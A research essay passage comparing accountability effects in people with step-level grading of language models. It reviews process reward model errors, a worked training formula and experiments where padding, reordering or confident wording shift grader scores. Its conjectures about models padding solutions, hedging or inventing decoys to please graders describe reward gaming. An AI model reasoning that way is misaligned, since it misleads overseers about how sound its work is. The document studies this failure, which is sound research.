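Later experiments in the same paper traced the effect to being identifiable, which led students to expect an evaluation and concentrate on their own weaknesses. The effect did not depend on Becker's high status or on only the accountable students having a particular person in mind. The students' focus on their weaknesses looks like pre-emptive self-criticism, and most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions were present. Becker was an expert whose opinion of the essay was unknown, and the students knew about the conversation before they chose their grades.

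But lower grades are not necessarily more accurate. The study compared the two groups' grades with each other, not with what the essays deserved. Some students may have marked themselves down because modesty is easier to defend than pride, in which case the conversation replaced one bias with another. People generally overrate themselves, so a small downward correction was probably an improvement on average, though not for a student who had written an excellent essay.

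### Answering for methods or for results

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for audiences that care about process fits most of the laboratory research. In the studies that Patil and colleagues review, people held accountable for their methods searched for information more thoroughly than people held accountable for their results, and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people held accountable for their methods also gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

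Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that holding people accountable for outcomes gives them a reason to do well without telling them how. It can also make them anxious, because a sensible decision may turn out badly. People who answer for their methods know that a defensible procedure will protect them. That reassurance may help them think, but the desire for protection can also lead managers to hire consultants to take the blame.

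De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in 2011 that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Process accountability improved performance where people could treat each clue separately and add up the results, such as when estimating a flat's rent from its size and its distance from the centre. The advantage did not extend to tasks in which clues have to be read together. For example, two medicines may each help a patient but do harm in combination, so adding up their separate benefits gives the wrong answer. Adding up is easier to explain than a feel for the whole pattern, so an audience that asks about methods may favour it even where it works less well.

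In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow a simple rule the experimenters had given them and tried to do better than it. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability encourages ingenuity. Ingenuity helps only if the rule can be beaten, and in tasks that involve a lot of chance, people who abandon a good rule will often do worse.

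Patil and colleagues also make a more basic criticism of the laboratory research. Most experimenters did not tell participants in the process groups what counted as a good method, whereas participants in the outcome groups often knew the standard for a good answer. The process groups therefore faced an audience whose views they did not know, which leads to self-criticism. In many organisations, by contrast, everyone knows the approved procedure and can satisfy the audience by following it, even if it is poor. The process groups also usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers took them seriously. Some outcome groups were only offered money for good results.

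Process accountability may have worked in the laboratory largely because nobody explained the process to participants. The laboratory results can still be correct, but they are a poor guide to workplaces with checklists. Even when the standard was unstated, process accountability did not always help. Patil and colleagues count the stronger decoy effect in Slaughter, Bagger and Li's hiring study among its harms.

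### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues tested process accountability with a known standard, real outcomes and plenty of time. Their experiment was part of a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 people, nearly all of them graduates, to answer for their accuracy, their process or both. Some worked alone and others in teams. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile or whether Ebola would reach a country in the European Union, and could revise each forecast until its question closed.

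Everyone first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which recommended, for example, checking how often similar events had happened before. Earlier research had found that this kind of training improved accuracy. People in the process group then received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was for behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the course.

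Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, putting 100% on a wrong answer scores 2, and always guessing 50% scores 0.5. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast. The third column shows the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer every time, on questions with two possible answers, to get the same score.

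| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The people who were accountable only for their process were the least accurate as a group. The difference was smaller for individuals, at 0.018 on the Brier score, and disappeared on another measure of error. Individuals in the process group did about as well on early questions as those accountable for accuracy but fell behind on later ones, so an hour-long laboratory study would have missed the difference.

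It is not very surprising that people judged on accuracy became more accurate. They also received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned the outcomes but got a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only at the end, so some of the difference may come from better feedback. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system and that better guidelines might have changed the result.

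Still, the guidelines were good ones. Forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate in all three groups, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them. Perhaps frequent updates and links to sources were partly signs of interest and knowledge, and rewarding them increased the updates and links more than the knowledge. Forecasters did not know exactly which kinds of behaviour counted, so they could not have just worked through a list.

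The last column of the table is the most relevant to justifiability bias. The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers saw the explanations without the forecasts, so they could respond only to the reasoning. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. The process group's extra persuasiveness was therefore useful, because it spread good information to more people. But persuasiveness was a poor guide to who forecast best, since the process group's own forecasts were the least accurate.

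Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for accuracy with a group that was not held accountable for anything. The unaccountable group scored 0.411 and the accountable group 0.282, a much larger difference than any in the table. Lack of training does not seem to explain the difference, because another group held accountable for accuracy, but without the training, scored 0.269. However, the unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, and Chang and colleagues describe the two groups as poorly matched. The comparison suggests that some accountability is better than none in forecasting, but it is weak evidence of how much better.

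Together, the tournament and the laboratory studies suggest that process accountability makes people less inclined to use a method because it is defensible when they have to work out for themselves what a good method is, but can make them more inclined to do so when they know what earns approval. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to tie people to standard practice, and the growing gap in accuracy fits that, but they did not measure whether the forecasters had become more conventional.

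### People who judge for a living

Professionals usually know whom they answer to and what those people like. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, had account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock's model predicts this when people know their audience's views, as agency staff usually do.

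Accountability can also strengthen other common prejudices. A 1989 study by Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter linked it to more age stereotyping, according to a review of research on accountability in organisations by Hall and colleagues (2015).

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), a Dutch study with a more encouraging result, adapted Tetlock's legal case for professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a chief executive whose semi-public organisation had gone bankrupt, half suggesting mismanagement and half innocence. They had limited time and could not take notes. They then estimated the chance that the executive was guilty and justified their answer from memory.

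Both 77 professional regulators and 86 students gave too much weight to whichever evidence came last, and the regulators were no better than the students at resisting this. But nearly half of the regulators recalled the evidence without mistakes, compared with 8% of the students. Telling some participants that others would assess their judgments made no difference, apparently because many of them had missed or ignored the message.

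The researchers therefore tried again with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. Those who did recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in writing. Expecting a well-informed audience that had not revealed its views helped them remember the evidence. This does not prove that they reached better conclusions, because the evidence was balanced and the case had no correct answer.

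Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched for accountability experiments published up to 2016 and found 266 in 211 studies. According to the Dutch paper, which draws on their review, 83% of this research was done in laboratories and 73% used students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide.

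It is therefore fairly safe to say that accountability makes people try harder, at least when they notice it. It is much less generally true that the effort improves their judgment, and the effects are probably smaller for experienced staff than for the students in experiments. This is consistent with the finding that auditors' dilution did not change when researchers made them accountable. Professionals may also have settled habits or just be less eager to please an experimenter.

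### A rule for telling when accountability will help

The judgment that is easiest to justify tends to be the accurate one when a person can satisfy the audience only by doing the work that accuracy requires.

In Tetlock's legal case, that work was to consider all the evidence, and anyone who had ignored half of it would have struggled to answer an informed questioner. The students who chose beers could satisfy their audience without such work by pointing to the decoy, and those who predicted Robert's grades could do so by finding a meaning in his tennis. A forecaster could also earn a good process score with a clear, well-sourced explanation of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

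These cases suggested the rule, so they don't test it. Applying it to a new case means finding the easiest answer the audience would accept and asking whether someone who had made a bad judgment could give that answer just as well.

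## The argument from accountable people to graded models

When a developer trains a language model on step grades, the grader is the model's audience, and a bad step may satisfy that audience as easily as a good one. The argument that this makes reasoning worse has four premises:

1. A grader scores what the model writes, by features the grader can check.
2. Some unsound steps score well, and some sound ones score badly.
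3. Training makes whatever scores well more likely, whether or not the model aims to please.
4. Nothing else in training corrects the gap between score and soundness.

If all four are true, step-level supervision shifts reasoning towards the defensible at the expense of the sound.

The argument depends on facts about graders and training, and none of its premises mentions people. The experiments on accountable students can make some of these premises more plausible.

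### Is a checkable step a sound one?

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because a grader can only reward what it is able to read and check.

A mathematician might reject premise 2. A mathematical solution is sound if each line follows from earlier ones and the last line answers the question, and a careful grader checks for both. If a calculation is too hard to follow in one line, the model can split it into five easy ones, so requiring checkable steps makes the solution longer but no less sound. This objection is close to decisive for proofs that a computer checks line by line.

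It is weaker for solutions in ordinary language, because every line can be true even though the reasoning as a whole doesn't work. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct solutions, kept the right final answers, and tested how graders marked them. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed a fact from the question or had a model write a circular argument. In the garden fence problem, for example, "The garden is a square with sides of 4 metres, so the fence is 16 metres long" contains no false statement but omits the step from the side length to the total. Even leading models often gave damaged solutions full marks.

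The reply may not extend far beyond mathematics either. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether step supervision in mathematics, where errors are fairly unambiguous, will help models find errors in medicine, law or biology. Suppose a doctor rightly senses that a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern but can cite only experience, while a colleague cites a published guideline. A grader that rewards what it can check will prefer the colleague's answer, even though the guideline doesn't fit this patient.

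### What a score does in training

Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they started with. Training then aims for the highest value of

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the known solution to this problem to study step grades. The best possible model under the penalty writes each step with

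new probability = old probability × e^(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

where e is about 2.718 and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels out when comparing two steps that could come next in the same solution:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β)

Suppose a grader gives 0.8 to a fluent wrong step and 0.6 to an awkward right step, and the starting model writes the right step three times as often as the wrong one. The table counts only cases where the model writes one of these two steps.

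| Penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Odds of wrong against right | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.2 (strong) | 2.7 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 0.05 (weak) | 54.6 | 18.2 | 95% |

With the weak penalty, a difference of 0.2 in the scores changes the model from usually right at this point to nearly always wrong. The formula has no term for the model's goals or its information about the grader, so the result would be the same for a model with no information that a grader existed. This calculation is the argument for premise 3.

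The formula also resembles the model V + wJ. On a logarithmic scale, a step's new probability is its old one plus the score times 1/β, minus a constant. So 1/β acts like w, the weight of the audience, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger w. But the old probability is a poor stand-in for V, because it measures how likely the old model was to write a step, which may have little to do with how good the step is.

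The formula gives two reasons for caution about the argument. First, only the difference between scores matters. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a grader gives 0.85 to a correct step and 0.80 to one with a subtle arithmetic error. The grader badly overrates the wrong step, yet training still favours the right one. For premise 2, the argument therefore needs wrong steps to score higher than the right steps the model could have written in the same place, not just to score high.

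Second, the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion and scored each step separately. Real training stops earlier, and it often counts the scores of later steps too, so a wrong step that soon leads to an obvious contradiction may lower the model's total score. The 95% in the table shows how strongly training could push in the wrong direction, and is not a forecast.

### Picking one answer from many

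A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate many solutions and submit one that the grader accepts. If the grader is faulty, its errors limit how well this method can work, however many solutions the developer generates.

Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and a the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and suppose for now that it accepts every correct one. If p is 30% and a is 20%, then out of 1,000 solutions the grader accepts all 300 correct ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. A solution picked at random from these 440 has a 68% chance of being correct. In general the chance is

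p ÷ (p + (1 − p)a)

The number of solutions doesn't appear in the formula. Generating 100,000 solutions instead of 1,000 would give the grader more of both kinds in the same proportion. More attempts help only by making it more likely that the grader accepts something.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Grader accepts 5% of wrong ones | Accepts 20% | Accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 67% |
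| 30% | 90% | 68% | 46% |
| 2% | 29% | 9% | 4% |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because people are most likely to want many attempts at a problem the model rarely solves. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing solutions to train on. The more attempts a model needs before one passes the checker, the more likely that pass is to be false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) already considered code that passes its tests but contains subtle bugs. If a false pass does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct one, it is best not to attempt the problem at all.

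Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the formula that accepting wrong solutions limits accuracy, while rejecting right ones only slows the search. That is true of a grader that makes just one kind of mistake. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that covers both kinds. If the grader accepts only a share t of the correct solutions, the limit becomes

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)a)

If the grader in the first example rejects half of the correct solutions, perhaps because they are awkwardly written, the limit falls from 68% to 52%. Training is also equally sensitive to both kinds of error. Lowering a right step's score by 0.2 changes its odds against a wrong step exactly as much as raising the wrong step's score by 0.2.

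Developers often pick the solution with the highest score instead of any acceptable one. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores. That accuracy could be higher or lower than from picking at random among the accepted solutions. If the most polished wrong solutions score as well as the best correct ones, a longer search will find more of those wrong solutions.

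Selection can discard correct answers. In an example from Iyengar, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of competition problems, but choosing its most common answer to each problem got only about 43% right. Majority voting differs from step grading, but in both it is hard to recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones.

However, the limit on accuracy doesn't prove the argument's conclusion. In the first example, selection raised the share of correct solutions from 30% to 68%, so the faulty grader did much more good than harm. Wrong solutions that the grader accepts also rose, from 14% of everything the model wrote to 32% of what the developer submits. A user would see fewer wrong solutions than before, but the grader would have accepted all of them.

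The conclusion therefore combines two claims. The weaker one is that the errors that remain after grading are harder to notice, which follows almost automatically if the grader accepts some wrong solutions. The stronger one is that grading makes reasoning less sound than it would have been otherwise. This holds only if the grader scores wrong reasoning above right reasoning often enough to outweigh the cases it gets right.

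### Checking the answer as well

An obvious objection to premise 4 is that a developer who grades steps can also reward correct final answers. The faulty method in the garden fence problem happened to work for one garden, but over many problems, rewarding correct answers will favour the method that works, however good the faulty one looks.

Economists have studied the same question in people. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked when a client is harmed by seeing an expert's decision as well as its outcome. His main example can be retold with advisers who predict whether companies will fail. Half of all companies fail. Good advisers recognise every company that will fail, but their evidence about companies that will survive is no better than a coin toss. Bad advisers' evidence is no better than a coin toss for any company. Half of the advisers are good, and no adviser knows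 which kind they are.

An adviser who follows the evidence is right 5/8 of the time. But suppose that the client sees the predictions and the adviser cares only about seeming able. The client starts with a 1/2 chance that the adviser is good and updates it as follows:

| Prediction | Company fails | Company survives |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "It will survive" | 0 | 1/2 |

Predicting failure never looks worse than predicting survival and sometimes looks better, so the adviser has no reason to report evidence that a company will survive. As a result, the advice is right only half the time. If the client sees only whether each prediction was right, the adviser does best by following the evidence, and accuracy returns to 5/8.

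Nobody in this example is lazy or irrational, so watching how experts decide can do harm even without any psychological bias. Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that transparency made committees worse at pooling what their members knew. Prat also cites a finding that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to the investors who choose them, whereas people usually choose mutual funds by their returns. The two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

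Prat also shows that the more likely a client is to observe results, the more safely it can observe decisions, because an expert who ignores the evidence then risks being exposed by a failure. This supports the objection to premise 4. But the client in the example always learns whether the prediction was right, and the adviser conforms anyway, so checking results doesn't always prevent conformity. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that observing results may even do harm when some mistakes are much worse than others. For example, a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible may tell everyone that they don't have a rare disease.

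Prat's client cannot pay the adviser for being right, but a developer can reward a model's correct answers directly and give less weight to grades on its reasoning steps. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar mix of incentives in finance, where some traders profit from good results but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" by breaking the firm's rules on risk.

This remedy works only when somebody can check the answers. The research organisation Ought recommends supervising the process partly because it lets developers apply machine learning where they have no outcomes to train on, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for the tasks where step grading is most attractive. A developer could add more graders instead, but graders often make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers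 to one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language model judges.

### Compared with what?

Grading a model's reasoning steps may leave a gap between what scores well and what is sound, but developers need some way to grade, so they should compare that gap with the one left by grading only final answers. A person who grades only the final answer may also reward a confident tone, a welcome conclusion or a neat layout. In the long term, Ought worries about systems that learn to game measures of outcomes, and it considers it safer to supervise the process.

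If a program can check the answer, a model has little room to please anyone with a wrong one. But grading the answer alone rewards good reasoning only to the extent that it leads to right answers. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that chess models trained with step supervision reasoned better than equally accurate models trained on outcomes alone. The experiment was a favourable case for step grading, because the training program checked the models' claims about each position against the facts instead of asking a grader how convincing they seemed.

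If a person or another model has to judge the answer, it is much less clear whether step grading or outcome grading is better. A grader who reads the steps has more chances to notice a mistake, but the model also has more chances to impress the grader. The four premises cannot settle this, because all four could be true of step grading even if outcome grading were worse. Comparing the two would require a measure of soundness that neither grader had influenced.

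### Expecting an audience and being selected by one

People in the accountability experiments changed their judgments because they expected an audience, even though in most of the experiments the audience never had to judge anything. For Tetlock and Boettger's students, thinking about the interview before predicting Robert's grades was enough to change their predictions.

In training, the grader has its effect after the model has written something. Step grades can select for some kinds of reasoning even if the model isn't trying to please the grader, just as a gardener who keeps seeds only from the reddest tomatoes will eventually grow redder ones. A model might also learn to predict what its grader will reward, which would be closer to what people do, but premise 3 doesn't require it.

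Accountable people and graded models differ in ways that affect what the human studies can support. People have to guess what their audience will accept and may guess wrong, whereas training selects for whatever actually raises the score, including behaviour that suits quirks of the grader nobody would have guessed. A trained model may also keep its habits when it works without a grader, while people can go back to their own standards when nobody is watching.

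The studies therefore provide little evidence about premise 3. They are more useful for premise 2, since they suggest which weak arguments a reasonable audience might accept, such as pointing to a decoy. But they mostly measured what people thought an audience would accept, so the best evidence for premise 2 has to come from graders.

If the comparison with people holds, it doesn't favour step grading. When a grader scores thousands of attempts by the same standards, the scores show what it rewards. The grader is then like an audience whose views are known, and research on people predicts conformity to such an audience rather than self-criticism. The closest human case is probably the forecasters who were scored monthly on their process. They wrote persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts.

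Some people look for objections to their own views when they don't know what their audience thinks. A developer could try to imitate an unknown audience by changing graders often, but this would more directly select for whatever pleases the graders on average. The model would become more self-critical only if self-critical reasoning scored better, which may happen if the graders notice different mistakes.

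### Padding, hedging and easy targets

Some researchers have begun to study models in terms of accountability. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) aims to test whether models can defend their own reasoning on dilemmas, and whether they use different kinds of argument when reasoning than when justifying. Sun and colleagues suggest that better training for models could be inspired by the social incentives that make people wary of bad arguments. The three more specific parallels below are conjectures.

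Padding a solution with true but useless steps could work like the dilution effect. A grader that averaged step scores of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.9 would give a solution about 0.70. Five more trivial steps at 0.99 each would raise the average to 0.88 and partly hide the bad step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, so the same padding would slightly lower the result, from 0.18 to 0.17. Whether padding helps may therefore depend on how the step scores are combined. The roles also differ from those in the experiments, because the irrelevant material would weaken the grader's judgment rather than the graded model's.

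Hedging by a graded model could work like choosing a compromise. "This may suggest an infection" is harder to mark wrong than "this is an infection", just as Simonson's students expected a middle option to attract less criticism. Tetlock and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that people facing a stranger might avoid sharp disagreement by moving to the middle of the scale without thinking much. But a hedge is correct when the evidence is weak, so it would count as a bias only if the model were less definite than the evidence allowed.

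A model could also create its own decoys by raising weak alternatives only to dismiss them. Suppose it recommends buying a van instead of leasing one, and adds that another dealer sells the same van for more. The model is right to reject the other dealer, but that doesn't help decide whether to buy or lease. A grader might still take the comparison as a sign of care. A developer could test this by adding such a comparison to some solutions, changing nothing else, and checking whether the grades rise.

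## Which reasoning steps graders accept

Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball into hers. How likely are the bags to end up with the same contents? A language model worked out that there are 5 × 6 = 30 possible pairs of moves. It then wrote that Alice and Bob must exchange the same colour, that they can do this in five ways, one for each colour, and that the answer is 1/6. But Bob has two balls of that colour after Alice's move and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

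Lightman and colleagues give this step as an example of an error that their process reward model accepted. The step is defensible but unsound, since "five colours, so five ways" sounds right but counting the balls shows that it is wrong. Premise 2 of the argument holds only if graders give such steps high scores. Researchers can test this, without training any model on the scores, by having graders score steps that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

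### Accepting most steps, right or wrong

Agrawal and colleagues compared five graders on PRMBench, a test set with the wrong reasoning steps labeled. One grader, GPT-4o, is a general language model, and the other four are process reward models.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 17 |
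| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41 |

The widely used Qwen-PRM-7B accepts about 95% of correct steps but rejects only about 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of the correct steps. The last column suggests that the two models distinguish correct steps from wrong ones about equally well, and that GenPRM-7B is simply stricter.

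The high acceptance rates also make Qwen look more useful than it is. About 89% of the steps it accepts are correct, but judging from the paper's figures, about 86% of all the steps in this test are correct, so a grader that accepted every step would score only about three percentage points lower on this measure.

Some of the "wrong" steps may be unnecessary rather than false. In PRMBench's error categories, Qwen scored 52 out of 100 on "simplicity" and 71 on "soundness". A model trained to score well with this grader might therefore learn to add unnecessary steps more readily than false ones.

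### Learning from pairs

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data and the way graders learn from them. In PRM800K, the dataset of human labels that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of steps are labelled correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. A grader usually learns from one step at a time, and training penalises it for giving a correct step a low probability of being correct or a wrong step a high one. Under that rule, a grader that couldn't tell correct steps from wrong ones would do best by giving every step a probability of 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would accept every step.

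The dataset is a less natural sample than this account suggests. In a small first phase, 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly. For the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues picked wrong solutions that their current grader rated highly, and only 13.2% ended correctly. The data used to train Qwen-PRM-7B may not have the same imbalance. According to *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), that grader was trained on 1.8 million examples, while a similar one trained on PRM800K used 264,000.

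*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that imbalance does harm. It tested judges on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake, if there was one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a grader that accepts everything gets 0. A judge trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps scored 60.5. Training with the natural imbalance lowered the score to 47.9, and the judge called steps correct too often. Only about 56.5% of the unbalanced labels were positive, so even a mild imbalance seems to matter.

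The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, called PRISM, trains the grader on pairs. Each pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by a right step in one case and a wrong step in the other. The training program then tries to reduce

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of right step − score of wrong step)))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69 whether both are high or both are low, so a grader can't lower it by calling every step correct. The loss falls to 0.51 if the right step scores 0.4 higher than the wrong one and rises to 0.91 if it scores 0.4 lower.

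Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from existing human labels. To get more, they took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong at an earlier point. For example, an equation's root counted as wrong if it came before the algebra that leads to it. This produced about 220,000 pairs without new labelling. But many of these "wrong" steps are true statements that come too early, so the method may also teach a grader to mark down a sound shortcut.

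PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that Qwen accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The grader became better at telling right steps from wrong ones, not just stricter, since the gap between its acceptance rates for the two grew from 26 points to 40. But most steps in this test were correct, so the additional correct steps it rejected outnumber the additional wrong steps it caught. In 1,000 steps, it would accept about 66 wrong ones instead of 97, but reject about 109 correct ones instead of 37. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade because they think accepting wrong steps does more harm.

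On ProcessBench, the benefit nearly disappears. The combined score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on school-level problems and fell on the three harder sets.

The results also suggest that imbalance is not the whole explanation. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the same grader on individual steps from the paired data, it still accepted 67.3% of wrong steps, compared with 61.8% when it learned from comparisons. Pairs contain as many wrong steps as right ones, so balanced data should have helped more if imbalance had been the main problem.

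Premise 2 requires wrong steps to outscore the right steps they compete with, and the way Agrawal and colleagues selected their training pairs gives only indirect evidence on this. They discarded pairs in which the grader, Qwen, already scored the wrong step higher, because such pairs are hard to learn from. About 12,000 of the 26,000 human-labelled pairs went into training. If this rule explains all the exclusions, Qwen scored the wrong step above the right one, or nearly level with it, in about half of the pairs.

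### How far human labellers agree

Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked an acceptable step positive if it made progress towards the solution and neutral if it did not. Before the second phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept testing labellers afterwards and removed those whose quality fell too far.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find only the first major mistake. They still dropped about 20% of their data because the annotators disagreed too much or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

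The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. The table covers only the solutions they kept.

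| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because two annotators can both see that a solution fails and still blame different steps. But on the hardest problems, three experts who had the reference solution gave the same answer less than half the time.

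Expert annotators rarely agreed that every step was correct when the final answer was wrong. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems. Checking final answers cannot reveal mistakes they missed in solutions with correct answers, and single labellers without a reference solution probably do worse. These studies measure how often people disagree rather than which kinds of wrong step one person tends to accept. The clearest examples of accepted mistakes come from a model trained on people's labels. They include the miscounted balls and a solution that subtracts 12x from only one side of an equation.

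Graders also disagree outside mathematics. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution. In 8% to 28% of the solutions, depending on the subject, only two of the three agreed, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the data overall. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, people checked 450 automatic step labels by hand and corrected 46 of them.

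In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents to answer questions, a leading model checked step labels that another model had produced. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two agreed at 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. The labeller had to decide whether a reasoning step added "new useful information", which is a vaguer question than whether an answer is right. A grader that learns from such labels may have to judge reasoning mostly by its appearance.

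### Padding, reordering and the word "clearly"

Another way to find out what graders respond to is to change how a solution looks without changing whether it is correct. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, had a model write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematical problems and then spoil half of them with a plausible mistake in the middle. They kept 4,687 solutions and altered them in three ways:

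- They padded solutions with steps such as "Let me restate what we have so far", followed by a paraphrase.
- They reordered steps that did not depend on one another.
- They put words such as "clearly", "obviously" or "by definition" at the start of steps.

Shihab and colleagues scored each solution by the average of its step scores. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s. The new average is (kr + ms) ÷ (k + m), so

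change in average = m × (s − r) ÷ (k + m)

This is positive only if s is greater than r. Padding raises a solution's score only if the added steps score above the solution's existing average. Here is what happens when two restatements that score 0.9 join a four-step solution:

| Solution | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The same padding raises the weak solution's score and slightly lowers the strong one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. As with the dilution effect in people, padding can make good and bad solutions harder to tell apart even when it doesn't raise scores overall.

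Math-Shepherd, one of the five process reward models in the study, behaved this way. Padding lowered its average score by 0.027, so the restatements must have scored slightly below the original steps. Padding also made its scores a worse guide to correctness. The next table shows the correlation between each grader's scores and whether the answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table also includes Llama-3-8B, a general language model used as a judge.

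| Grader | Unaltered | Padded | Reordered | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B judge | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Qwen (the same grader that Agrawal and colleagues tested) and DeepSeek were most sensitive to padding, and Math-Shepherd and Skywork to reordering. Padding raised Qwen's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Solutions with low initial scores reach that threshold more easily, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 is already 10%, while a solution that starts above 0.91 can't gain 10% on a scale that ends at 1.

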